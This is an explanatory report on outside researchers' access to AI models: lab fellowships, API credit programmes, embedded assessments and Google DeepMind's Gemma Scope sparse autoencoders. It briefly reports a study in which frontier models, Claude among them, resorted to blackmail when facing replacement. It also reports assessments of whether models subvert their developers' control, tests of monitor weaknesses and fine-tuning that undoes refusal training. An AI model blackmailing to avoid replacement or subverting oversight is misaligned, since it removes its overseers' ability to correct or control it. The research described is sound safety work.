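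It is harder to say whether the same explanation holds for closed models. Cloud, Le and their colleagues reliably found subliminal learning in OpenAI models that they fine-tuned through the company's API. Nief and colleagues focused on open-weight models because OpenAI does not disclose how that service fine-tunes a model. If it uses something like LoRA, the two sets of results may well agree, but an outside researcher would need OpenAI's help to find out.

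The programme's other products vary a good deal:

- One fellow developed a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) after seeing only a few examples. Anthropic made it a key part of the stricter protections it uses for more dangerous models.
- Fellows built AI agents that found weaknesses worth $4.6 million in blockchain contracts, along with two flaws that nobody had known about.
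- In a test of 16 frontier models in simulated companies, models from several labs resorted to harmful behaviour, including blackmail, when they faced replacement or a conflict with their goals.
- Fellows also contributed to the auditing tool Petri, the open circuit-tracing library and persona vectors, a method for tracking a model's character traits in its activations.

The jailbreak defence is good evidence that Anthropic uses fellows' work. The blackmail study is better evidence of the company's motives, because Claude was among the models that behaved badly and Anthropic still advertises the study.

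### OpenAI's fellowship and the closed safety teams

OpenAI (2026) announced a pilot called the OpenAI Safety Fellowship on 6 April. It runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. Applications closed on 3 May, and OpenAI promised to notify successful candidates by 25 July. Fellows receive a monthly stipend, help with compute and a mentor at the company. They can work remotely or from Constellation's Berkeley workspace, as Anthropic's fellows do. By the end they must produce a substantial piece of work, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset.

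The priority topics for OpenAI's fellowship include safety evaluation, oversight of AI agents, privacy-preserving safety methods and serious misuse. OpenAI also invited social scientists and people who study how humans use computers, so the fellowship covers more disciplines than Anthropic's safety track. Fellows get API credits but no access to internal systems, so they cannot read the activations of OpenAI's closed models.

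The announcement drew criticism for its timing. Hours earlier, The New Yorker had reported that OpenAI had dissolved its superalignment and AGI-readiness teams, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026). Ronan Farrow, one of the two reporters on the New Yorker story, pointed out the coincidence on social media. The Next Web added that the fellowship has outsiders work on safety questions at a distance from the company and does not restore its own safety teams. OpenAI had not yet publicly responded to the investigation's specific claims, but it had described the fellowship as a way to support independent research and develop new talent.

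The timing is weak evidence, because OpenAI could hardly have arranged a workspace, mentors and an application process in a few hours. It could still have chosen that day to announce them, since companies usually know when a long investigation is about to appear. The criticism about substitution is much stronger, because a fellow with API credits cannot study a model before release or argue for delaying it, as an internal team can. The fellowship might still produce good research, but it cannot replace the lost teams. It has two months left to run, so it is too early to judge the results.

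### Residents and conceptual researchers

In late 2026 Anthropic opened a residency for senior people from other technical fields, such as professors, company founders and experienced engineers. Placements last six weeks, three months or six months. The pay is equivalent to $350,000 to $500,000 a year, roughly twice a fellow's stipend. Residents have a mentor, a compute budget and time to study machine learning. They also work with frontier models, preferably in Anthropic's San Francisco offices. Applications closed on 22 November.

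Anthropic argued that AI research increasingly depends on the ability to frame a research agenda and judge what is worth doing, and that senior people from quantitative fields often have this ability already. Yet residents will work on problems that Anthropic's researchers outline. The British version of the job also involves a "scoped project", according to Jobmeerkat's *Anthropic Research Resident* (2026), an extract from the advertisement. A physicist new to the field probably does need somebody to suggest a first problem, and six weeks is too short to find a good one alone. But Anthropic will benefit little from the physicist's judgement about what to study unless the physicist stays on.

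Anthropic's four-month fellowship for people with a background in philosophy, cognitive science, economics, policy or law sounds the most exploratory of these programmes. It runs from 12 January to 8 May 2027. The advertisement, *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow*, offers $100,000 to $167,000, at least 50% more than a safety fellow's stipend. Unlike most safety fellows, these researchers can use some of Anthropic's internal tools for evaluating models.

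Much of the work, however, is testing and improving Claude. A philosopher might write hard cases in ethics, and an economist modelling problems with known answers. Fellows also design reinforcement learning environments, in which a model attempts tasks and receives scores that developers can use to train the next model. A philosopher's judgement about what counts as a good argument could therefore shape how Claude reasons.

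The fellowship might help safety. Anthropic counts AI safety among the subjects whose important questions have no single checkable answer, and a model that reasoned better about such questions could help researchers work on alignment. It would also be a more useful product for lawyers and economists. The fellowship is better described as research on Claude's reasoning that may have some safety benefit than as support for philosophers pursuing their own questions about alignment.

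### Where the fellows go

Anthropic has published some of the career figures needed to judge how much these programmes serve recruitment. Over 40 percent of the first cohort later joined the company full-time, according to an earlier version of its programme page. The current version gives a figure of over 35 percent for past cohorts in general. Rumage reported that between 25 and 50 percent of fellows in previous cohorts received an offer, which is consistent with both figures.

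The share of fellows Anthropic hired has changed much less than the number. If the first cohort was as large as planned, 40 percent of it was four to six people, and 35 percent of 200 would be 70. That number may be somewhat lower, because some of the 200 may not have finished yet. In an advertisement for someone to lead the programme, Anthropic wrote that the fellowship and similar collaborations had recently led to a majority of its research papers and of the new hires on its Alignment Science team.

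A small change in the entry requirements supports the same conclusion. For the pilot, Anthropic looked for people who were excited about doing safety research full-time, including after the fellowship. By 2026 it also described a suitable candidate as someone who "would be interested in a full-time role at Anthropic". An applicant who plans to return to a university may still get in, but the company is now openly looking for future employees.

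Whether the fellowship takes people away from independent research depends on what the fellows would have done otherwise. If a software engineer who has never worked on safety spends four months learning the field and then joins Anthropic, the field gains a researcher. If a doctoral student already working on alignment joins, a university loses a researcher it might have kept. Anthropic reports that it has helped "many more" fellows into safety jobs at other organisations, but it gives no number and does not break fellows down by previous occupation.

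Anthropic's researchers also mentor people through MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers run outside the labs. According to MATS, participants who work with these mentors often go on to work at Anthropic, OpenAI or the nonprofit Redwood Research. This suggests that the labs would attract many new researchers even without their own fellowships, because they have so many of the jobs.

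The junior fellowship probably trains more people than it takes from independent research, because it recruits widely from outside the field. The residency is more likely to reduce independent research, because a professor who leaves for a lab also stops supervising doctoral students who might have done independent work for the next ten years. Anthropic wants every resident to be able to continue in AI research afterwards, "whether at Anthropic or elsewhere", but a university would find it hard to match the pay.

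### How exploratory the work can be

Four months is enough for some exploratory research. Subliminal learning was a strange idea with no obvious use in a product, but it took fairly little work to generate some numbers, fine-tune a model and ask it a question. If the effect had not appeared, the fellows could have tried another trait or another model within days. A mentor who knows the field can also steer a newcomer away from ideas that have already failed.

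Slow theoretical work fits these programs much less well. Anthropic asks for empirical projects, and someone who spent four months discovering that a question made no sense would have little to submit. Even the Alignment Project's longer grants may be too short for developing a new theory. Anthropic does allow some flexibility. Its fellows can get extensions, and participants in its MATS stream can pitch their own projects and frequently receive funding afterwards to finish them.

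Over 80 percent of the first cohort produced papers, while the current figure for published work is over 65 percent. Later fellows may have tried harder questions or been less experienced, or their papers may not be out yet, so these figures don't show how much risk fellows take. A rate close to 100 percent would be worrying, because it would suggest that mentors offered only projects that were sure to work.

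The prospect of a job could make fellows more cautious than the deadline does. A fellow who wants an offer has four months to impress a mentor, and may not want to spend them showing that the mentor's favourite method fails. Researchers with no stake in a result can more easily ask whether it holds up, as Nief and colleagues did with subliminal learning the following year.

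## Access programs for closed models

Outside researchers who want to study a closed model depend on the access that its lab sells or gives away. This is usually API access, but a lab can provide much deeper access without handing over a copy of the model. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, reviewed published safety research and interviewed AI researchers about the access they needed. They found that researchers had dropped some lines of work, including work on behaviour that only the most capable models show, because they could not get suitable access.

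### What each level of access can answer

At the shallowest level, which researchers call black-box access, outsiders can only send text to a model and read its replies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes this as typical of most current outside evaluations. It is enough to show that a behaviour can occur. For example, a single transcript of a model blackmailing somebody in a simulated company proves that this can happen. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, accept closed models for this kind of existence proof but are far more wary of using them to explain behaviour, because the product behind an API may combine the model with hidden instructions, filters and web search. If the product refuses a question, an outsider cannot tell whether the model refused or a filter stopped the question first.

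The next level of access adds output probabilities. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it gives every possible next token a probability. Researchers who can see these probabilities can tell how likely a model was to give a different answer. Suppose an AI agent asks a model for permission to delete a security log, and the model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of answering "yes". Researchers who see only the answers would need about 30,000 attempts to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a "yes", while those who see the probabilities would need one attempt. Such rare errors matter because a model that handled a million of these requests a day would give the wrong answer about 100 times.

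*Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers asked two OpenAI models whether a proposed action was justified, then asked again after removing the parts of the context that should not have counted. They measured the change in log P(yes) − log P(no). If the probability of "yes" fell from 98 to 88 percent, the written answer would usually stay the same, but this difference would drop from about 3.9 to 2.0.

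The two models were GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both fairly old by then. The other closed services the researchers tried either rejected the request or returned no usable probabilities. Even OpenAI gives probabilities only for the most likely tokens, according to *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026), so a very unlikely "yes" might not be included. Labs have a reason to be careful with these probabilities. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues warn in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) that outsiders can use them to work out a model's size and parts of its design.

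Fine-tuning lets a researcher test whether a model trained to refuse harmful requests still has the dangerous abilities those requests call for. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) cites several studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid this refusal training. If a model explains how to make a poison after fine-tuning on a hundred examples that never mention poisons, the ability was presumably there before the fine-tuning.

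OpenAI sells fine-tuning through its API, but results from the service reveal little about what fine-tuning does to the model itself. OpenAI does not disclose the training method, and *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that the service ran its own safety evaluation. The fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o-mini were safer on average than the original, which is a good sign for OpenAI's guardrails.

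A base model has completed only the first and longest stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. Later stages teach it to follow instructions, behave politely and refuse some requests. Researchers can compare the base model with the finished one to investigate which stage produced a bad habit. If a chatbot flatters its users but the base model hardly does so when it continues similar conversations, the later training probably caused the flattery. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) points out that labs could offer base models through an API without releasing any weights. Harrington and Vermeulen (2024), in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, found that researchers often still could not get access to them.

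Labs also make "helpful-only" versions of their models, which follow instructions but haven't been trained to refuse harmful ones. An evaluator can use one to find out whether a model that doesn't help with a pathogen is unable to help or has only been trained to refuse. Labs have given a few evaluators access to these versions, but researchers with ordinary API accounts cannot use them.

The deepest level of access covers a model's activations and weights, which lets researchers study what the model represents internally but does not reveal in its output. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who suspects that a model tailors its answers to a user's politics. The auditor can train a classifier on the model's activations to guess whether the user is conservative or liberal. If no classifier can do this, the model probably isn't using that information.

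The classifier in this example will usually succeed, because a capable model will nearly always represent the fact that a user has just called herself a conservative. Its success therefore does not show that the model panders to anyone. Researchers would learn more by changing the internal representation from conservative to liberal, leaving the text alone and checking whether the answer changes. They would need permission to modify activations as well as read them, and Bucknall and Trager list modification as a separate kind of access. Neither experiment requires researchers to have their own copy of the weights. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement in which researchers run whatever analysis they like on the lab's servers but cannot copy the model.

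These levels are only roughly ordered. Charnock and colleagues put fine-tuning on custom data in the middle, while Casper and colleagues group it with access to weights. Some questions also can't be answered with any amount of access to the finished model. For example, determining whether training rewarded a model for deceiving its graders requires training records.

### What the labs offer

OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program* gives approved researchers up to $1,000 in API credits, which last 12 months and work only with models that are already public. OpenAI lists several subjects of interest, including alignment, misuse, fairness and interpretability (the study of how models work inside), and invites suggestions for more. Its suggested interpretability questions include "How do these models work, mechanistically?" The credits help little with that question because they buy the same API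 access that any customer has, and Michaelov and colleagues conclude that closed models are not sufficient for research on mechanisms.

According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, applicants must belong to a university, another research organisation or a nonprofit that does research, which excludes people with no affiliation. OpenAI reviews applications four times a year and expects to deliver credits four to six weeks after each review ends. Somebody who applies in early April, just after the March review, may therefore wait until August. Researchers must apply again if they move to another university or run out of credits partway through a project.

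Anthropic runs a similar program, the External Researcher Access Program, which gives researchers free API credits for work on AI safety and alignment. Anthropic describes it as a high-volume program, and it does not include access to unreleased or experimental models. Google's nearest equivalent is the Gemini Academic Program, which offers academics credits and higher usage limits for research in general, including safety research.

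The company decides who gets into each of these programmes. Harrington and Vermeulen worried in 2024 that this lets developers favour research that matches their own priorities or threatens their business less. OpenAI does check whether proposals fit its "objectives and research priorities", as any funder would. The sums are small enough that rejection doesn't have to end a project, at least if the researcher's university can provide $1,000. Rejection matters more to researchers with the least money, whom OpenAI especially wants to reach.

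### What $1,000 buys

$1,000 pays for many experiments with short questions and answers, or for a decent fine-tuning study on a small model. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* reports that in June 2025, fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini cost $17.42 on one standard set of instructions and $37.95 on another. At the lower price, a researcher checking whether subliminal learning works for ten different animals could train five student models for each. The 50 students would cost $871, leaving $129 for questioning them. At the higher price, the budget would cover only 26 students.

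Agents use up the money much faster because they read and write a lot of text during each task. If an agent uses 500,000 tokens per run, at an average price of $5 per million, each run costs $2.50. Comparing two safeguards on 20 tasks, with ten runs of each task per safeguard, takes 400 runs and costs $1,000. That is the whole grant, which leaves nothing for rerunning the experiment after fixing a bug or for repeating a surprising result. An Anthropic fellow, with $15,000 a month for compute, could spend the same amount every two days.

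Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* offers scientists who use AI as a tool up to $50,000 in credits per project through the AI for Science programme, 50 times OpenAI's maximum for safety researchers. Anthropic is also offering scientists 10,000 subscriptions for a year, with standard ones free and larger ones at $15 a month. AI for Science has already backed hundreds of projects, some with enough credits for months of work, according to Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists*.

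The two kinds of programme fund different work. A chemist wants to use Claude for chemistry, and if it works well, Anthropic gains a customer and publicity, whereas a safety researcher may want to find out how Claude fails. Commercial motives probably don't explain the whole gap, since protein design or a long mathematical search can use much more computing than a typical test of a chatbot's honesty. Thinking Machines Lab also offered safety researchers up to $50,000, so a grant of that size for safety work is possible.

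Safety researchers increasingly need AI as a research tool as well as an object of study. *Model access for third-parties*, an essay on an online forum, argues that the gap between the models available to lab employees and those available to outsiders may grow, and that closing it would let outsiders direct "billions of dollars in AI labour" towards making AI go well. If that is right, a university group using last year's model would be behind a lab's safety team because it could neither study the newest model nor use it to help with the research.

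### Deeper access for assessors

In 2026 a few outsiders got much deeper access, but as assessors. In March a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls this the first embedded assessment of a frontier lab, meaning that outside evaluators get access to internal systems, staff and documents much as employees do. METR and Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. They could not query the model involved, and they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

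That attack also strengthened the case for letting outside evaluators into labs earlier in a model's development. Evaluators had often tested only the final version, shortly before its release, and sometimes very quickly. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues found that outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that even a thorough test of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

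In September 2026 Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems, shortly after Anthropic made a similar pledge. On 16 November OpenAI named its first four embedded assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave) and Goodfire (an interpretability company).

The work open to outside researchers varies a good deal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to subvert the company's control over them. OpenAI is giving the team selected unreleased models, versions saved during training, relevant training data and records from its monitoring systems. METR is due to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far.

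Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff can use a handful of models, at least one of them internal, and read the models' raw reasoning. They are checking how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception and similar behaviour. Transluce takes no payment and controls its report, but OpenAI approves each staff member and can request redactions. Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will see the full findings. Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's.

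Outside critics said much the same. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None of them can read employees' conversations on OpenAI's internal Slack. Even Apollo can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else at the company approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026), which would give employees good reason not to report problems.

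OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and have a way to get official statements about what they learn informally. The lack of standards reasonably explains a cautious pilot, but Altman had already chosen a standard when he compared the access to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sensibly welcomes the pilot, since nobody forced OpenAI to run it, but says it does not meet Altman's commitment.

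Even full employee access would not turn these assessments into exploratory research. In September OpenAI had published four areas for assessors to test and seven principles for their work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Apollo is to assess four claims, including that training did not encourage models to subvert control. Apollo Research's own *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends building assessments around safety claims that evaluators can verify or disprove. This is a strength in an audit, because a company can evade a vague criticism more easily than a claim shown to be false.

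OpenAI's pilot suits exploratory research badly. If a Transluce researcher noticed in the third week that a model's reasoning changes oddly whenever it discusses its own training, following that up might take a year, different models and access to activations. Transluce could ask for more access, but OpenAI would decide, and the pilot would end three weeks later. METR has the most freedom, because it sets its own priorities within the training run it is studying. Goodfire has the one assignment that centres on a model's internals, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thought this arrangement looked a lot like contract work, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns.

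### How access ends

On 20 March 2023 OpenAI announced that it would shut down Codex, its model for writing code, three days later. Researchers had built many studies on Codex, and some were in the middle of experiments. After they protested, OpenAI partly reversed its decision and let researchers keep using Codex through the Researcher Access Program. The reversal suggests that the company had not thought much about researchers when it set the date. Everyone else still lost access, and researchers who had been ordinary users now needed OpenAI's approval.

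Most closed models disappear because companies routinely retire old products. Michaelov and colleagues mention a study that found accuracy at recognising prime numbers changed by up to 60 percent between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both GPT-3.5 versions are now gone, so nobody outside OpenAI can repeat that part of the study. Outside researchers will eventually be unable to repeat any finding about a closed model, including findings about the misbehaviour that safety researchers most want to prevent in later models.

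A model can also change during a study without being retired. A company may update the version behind a name, or alter its filters and hidden instructions. In 2023 Bucknall and Trager asked labs to offer stable versions that would remain available after newer models came out. Michaelov and colleagues similarly ask companies to let users choose an exact version, commit to keeping it for a reasonable period, and give researchers some assurance that this will happen. As of March 2026 they knew of no company that did all of this. Researchers can record the version and date of every experiment, but this only helps others recognise when they are no longer testing the same system.

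Researchers can also lose their accounts. Someone who tests whether a model will help write malware has to ask it for malware, and an automated system may mistake this for an attack. Harrington and Vermeulen found that companies could suspend or close the accounts of people doing such tests, and that few companies had an adequate appeals process. Grantees in OpenAI's programme must still follow the company's usage policies, and they can appeal through its help centre if they think it has banned them by mistake.

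A government can cut off access to a model even when the lab wants to keep it open. In June 2026 Anthropic revoked access to new models under a directive from the US government. Researchers regained access to Codex by protesting, but that would not work against such an order, because the lab would have to defy the government to restore access. Governments can also help decide who gets access. Anthropic is working with the US government on an access programme for life scientists who want to use its Mythos-class models, and it has enrolled the first participants. A university group with a five-year project would then depend on both the lab and the government, and either could change its priorities during that time.

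### Protections that do not rest on goodwill

A safe harbour would protect researchers who break a company's usage terms in good faith while looking for dangers, provided they handle what they find responsibly. The company would promise not to sue them and, ideally, not to close their accounts. Harrington and Vermeulen found that some companies had safe harbours in their policies for reporting security flaws, but doubted that these were strong enough to keep researchers from avoiding risky subjects. A voluntary promise still depends on the company's goodwill, although a published one is harder to withdraw quietly.

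Legislators could make the protection binding, but efforts to do so have made little progress. In October 2024 the US Librarian of Congress declined to exempt research on generative AI from the law against bypassing technical protections. An exemption would have reduced researchers' risk of being sued, but companies could still have closed their accounts without going to court.

Laws that require outside access have made more progress, mostly for auditors. The EU's code of practice commits signatories to having qualified independent evaluators test their models. The code calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues propose three levels that could fill the gap, from black-box access for minor updates to access to activations and weights for models much more capable than their predecessors. In Illinois, SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire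 an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with its safety requirements. Neither rule gives outside researchers a right to try exploratory ideas on closed models.

A better precedent for exploratory research may be the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets researchers choose a question about risks to society and request data from very large online platforms to study it. Two nonprofits, AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics, have tried to use it to get data from Microsoft about how the public uses its Copilot chatbot. The law covers AI only where it is part of such a platform, and it concerns data about a service, so it would be hard to apply to a model's activations. Harrington and Vermeulen recommended that policymakers create an independently run access programme for AI models. The labs would then no longer choose the researchers. The programme would also need people who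 could tell a promising strange idea from a bad one, and the Alignment Project's experience suggests that this takes a lot of expert time.

Anthropic has gone furthest in promising to preserve old models. In November 2025 it committed to keeping the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. This prevents the permanent loss of a model, but researchers cannot run a model while its weights are only in storage. The main cost of keeping an old model available is reserving chips for a few users. A lab could avoid most of that cost by running each retired model for one week a year and letting researchers queue experiments for that week.

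## Gemma Scope: releasing trained sparse autoencoders

Researchers can record all the activations of an open-weight model, but they still have to interpret them. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope provides trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for this purpose. These small networks rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Google DeepMind released the first version on 31 July 2024 and a much larger one in December 2025. By then, the team behind both had decided to focus its own research elsewhere.

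### Why activations are hard to read

Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model in its family, represents every token at each layer as a list of 2,304 numbers, a dimension given in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026). A researcher can't assume that each number stands for one concept, because a single unit of a network often responds in unrelated contexts. For example, the same unit might be active for both Korean text and legal citations, so a researcher couldn't tell from a high value which of the two the model had detected.

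*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) gives the usual explanation, which is that models represent more concepts than they have numbers to hold them. Each concept is a direction, a particular pattern across all 2,304 numbers. Only 2,304 directions can be exactly perpendicular, but far more can fit if they overlap slightly. The overlap does little harm as long as only a few concepts are active at once. Researchers call this superposition, and it is still a hypothesis.

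An SAE is designed to undo the overlap without a predefined list of concepts. Training finds a large set of directions, a few of which can be combined to approximate any given activation. People, or another language model, then read the texts in which each direction is active and guess what it represents.

### The mathematics of an SAE

Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, define an SAE with two formulas. The encoder takes an activation x, a list of n numbers, and computes how active each feature is:

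f = JumpReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

The decoder turns the result back into an approximation of x:

x′ = W_dec f + b_dec

W_enc and W_dec are large tables of learned numbers, and b_enc and b_dec are learned offsets. The list f has one entry for each of the M features, and M is much larger than n. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction. The decoder multiplies each active feature's direction by that feature's strength and adds the results.

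Training adjusts these numbers to reduce a loss with two parts:

loss = ‖x − x′‖² + λ‖f‖₀

The first part is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the number of nonzero features, known as L0, multiplied by a penalty λ. Without that penalty, the SAE could use thousands of features for every token, and the result would be no easier to read than the original activation.

JumpReLU decides which features count as active. Each feature has its own learned threshold. A score above the threshold passes through unchanged, and a score at or below it becomes zero. Suppose that an SAE with four features processes a word from a French recipe:

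| Feature | Score from the encoder | Threshold | Output of JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| French text | 3.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Legal language | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Computer code | −1.2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Cooking | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Two features are active, so L0 is 2. An ordinary ReLU, which zeroes only negative scores, would also have kept the weak signal for legal language. Cooking keeps its full strength of 0.9, although it only just cleared its threshold, because the threshold determines whether a feature is active without reducing its strength. Earlier SAEs discouraged weak features by penalising the total strength of all features, which also weakened the strong ones.

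The penalty λ for each active feature determines whether the SAE should use the feature for legal language. Suppose the activation has just two numbers, x = (3.6, 1.0), and the directions are (1, 0) for French, (0.6, 0.8) for cooking and (0, 1) for legal language. With no offset, the French and cooking features rebuild x as (3.54, 0.72), a squared error of 0.082. Adding the legal feature at its score of 0.4 gives (3.54, 1.12) and cuts the error by 0.064, to 0.018. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is larger than this reduction, so the SAE does better without the legal feature. If λ is 0.05, the SAE does better with it, and training will tend to lower the threshold.

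Thresholds are hard to train. Training usually works by checking how the loss changes when a number moves slightly, but in this example, raising the threshold for cooking from 0.80 to 0.81 changes nothing. Lieberum and colleagues therefore used an approximation that treats scores very close to a threshold as if they crossed it gradually.

The Gemma Scope paper also calls the dictionary's entries "latents" rather than "features", because an entry can help with reconstruction without matching any concept the model uses. This caution is sensible, though the looser term "features" has remained in use.

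### What the 2024 release contained

Gemma Scope covers every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, which have 26 and 42 layers. Google DeepMind trained SAEs at three sites in each layer. The first is the output of attention, which moves information between tokens. The second is the output of the MLP, which processes each token separately. The third is the residual stream, the running total to which attention and the MLP add their results. For the 27B model, Google DeepMind trained SAEs on the residual stream at only three layers.

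The main release has more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million features in total, though many of the features probably overlap. Most of these SAEs are for the two smaller models, which have 204 sites between them. Each site has SAEs of two widths (the width is the number of features), which makes 408. Google DeepMind also trained versions with different levels of sparsity, for a total of over 2,000 SAEs.

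For one layer in each of the two smaller models, the collection includes SAEs of six widths, doubling from about 16,000 features to 524,000. A broad feature in a narrow SAE often splits into several specialised ones in a wider SAE, so it is unclear whether a "natural" number of concepts exists. These SAEs are particularly useful for exploratory work because researchers can follow one concept across all six widths without training anything.

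Lieberum and colleagues measured the quality of each SAE by counting its active features and calculating how much of the variation in the activations it failed to reproduce. They also replaced the model's own activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next token. This test matters because a small numerical error can affect information the model uses. Errors in the residual stream worsened predictions the most, since all later layers depend on it.

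Interpretability was harder to measure. In an earlier study by the same team, human raters judged whether features made sense. A language model also wrote an explanation of each feature, and the researchers tested how well the explanation predicted when the feature would be active. Lieberum and colleagues acknowledged that the field had no agreed measure of a good SAE.

The SAEs also have a language bias. Of the kinds of text Lieberum and colleagues tested, reconstruction did the least harm on mathematics problems and the most on European Parliament proceedings in many languages. They suspected this was because the training text was mostly English. A researcher studying how Gemma handles Polish can therefore expect worse results than one studying English.

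### Why a university could train one but not all of them

An SAE has an encoder table and a decoder table of M × n numbers each, an offset and a threshold for each feature, and n offsets for the decoder. That makes 2Mn + 2M + n parameters. For Gemma 2 2B's residual stream, with n = 2,304 and M = 16,384, this is about 75.5 million parameters, or roughly 300 megabytes at four bytes each.

Almost any research group could train an SAE of this size. During a hackathon, *BioRefusalAudit* (2026) trained an even smaller one for Gemma 2 2B, with 6,144 features, on a laptop graphics card with 4 gigabytes of memory. The training data was a small collection of biology texts, so this SAE is no substitute for one that covers general text.

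Gemma 2 9B's dimension is 3,584, based on the ratio of dictionary size to dimension in *HalluSAE* (2026), so an SAE with 131,072 features at one of its sites has about 940 million parameters. If we treat every site as having its model's dimension, a single set of SAEs at the two standard widths has about 29 billion parameters for the 2B model and 133 billion for the 9B model. With nearly five sparsity levels on average, the total approaches 800 billion, which is consistent with the "hundreds of billions" that Lieberum and colleagues report.

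Training time grows in the same way. Google DeepMind could process a batch of 4,096 tokens for one of the 131,072-feature SAEs in 45 milliseconds on eight TPUv3 chips, an older generation of Google's AI hardware. At that speed, the full 8 billion tokens take about a day. Training one SAE at each of the 126 sites in the 9B model would take four months on the same eight chips. Training at five sparsity levels would take almost two years, whereas a university could borrow eight chips for a day, or perhaps a month.

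Storage was the other obstacle. Recomputing the activations for every training run takes a lot of compute, so Google DeepMind saved them to disk. But SAEs are so small that chips process the data faster than disks can easily supply it. The activations from one site in the 9B model took up about 100 tebibytes, or six 20-terabyte hard drives. Those from all the sites in both smaller models took up about 17 pebibytes, or nearly a thousand such drives. The whole project stored about 20 pebibytes and used over 20 percent as much compute as OpenAI used to train GPT-3, its 2020 large language model.

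*A Bunch of Matryoshka SAEs* presents SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 1B. Participants in MATS, the training programme for safety researchers, trained them with compute left over from their student stipend near the end of their term. The SAEs cover nearly every layer, but only the residual stream, and at a single width of 32,768 features. Each was trained on 750 million tokens, compared with 4 to 16 billion in Gemma Scope. This was a useful contribution from well-funded outsiders, but a complete suite still needed resources like Google's.

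### Gemma Scope 2

On 19 December 2025, Google DeepMind released a second version of Gemma Scope for the Gemma 3 models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs for every layer of all five models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Each SAE has separate versions for the base and chat models. The release also includes transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but approximate what a layer computes.

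According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the project stored about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as the first release, and trained over a trillion parameters. The company believes this is the largest open release of interpretability tools by any AI lab. Fuller coverage of the 27B model matters for safety research because some behaviour appears only in larger models. The first release covered only three layers of the largest Gemma model.

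Coverage is still uneven across layers. Every layer has SAEs of two widths, with about 16,000 and 262,000 features, and two sparsity levels. Only four layers per model have the full range of widths and sparsities, including SAEs with a million features. In *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, the guide to one part of the release, Google recommends the medium sparsity level, with 30 to 60 active features, for most tasks. But *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) notes that this level exists for only some layers. A researcher who wants to follow a feature through the whole model therefore has to use a setting that Google does not generally recommend.

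### What the new training methods were meant to fix

In the first release, the team controlled sparsity only indirectly. It set the sparsity penalty λ, trained the SAE and then measured how many features were active. In the Gemma 2 9B SAEs that *HalluSAE* used, the average number of active features ranged from 25 to 42 across layers, which complicates comparing them.

For Gemma Scope 2, the team replaced the simple count with a penalty that grows with the square of the distance from a target:

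penalty ∝ λ(‖f‖₀ − target)²

With a target of 50, an SAE receives the same penalty for using 60 features on a token as for using 40. The original penalty always favoured fewer features, but this one pushes the count toward the target from either side. It also acts weakly near the target and strongly far from it, which makes training more stable.

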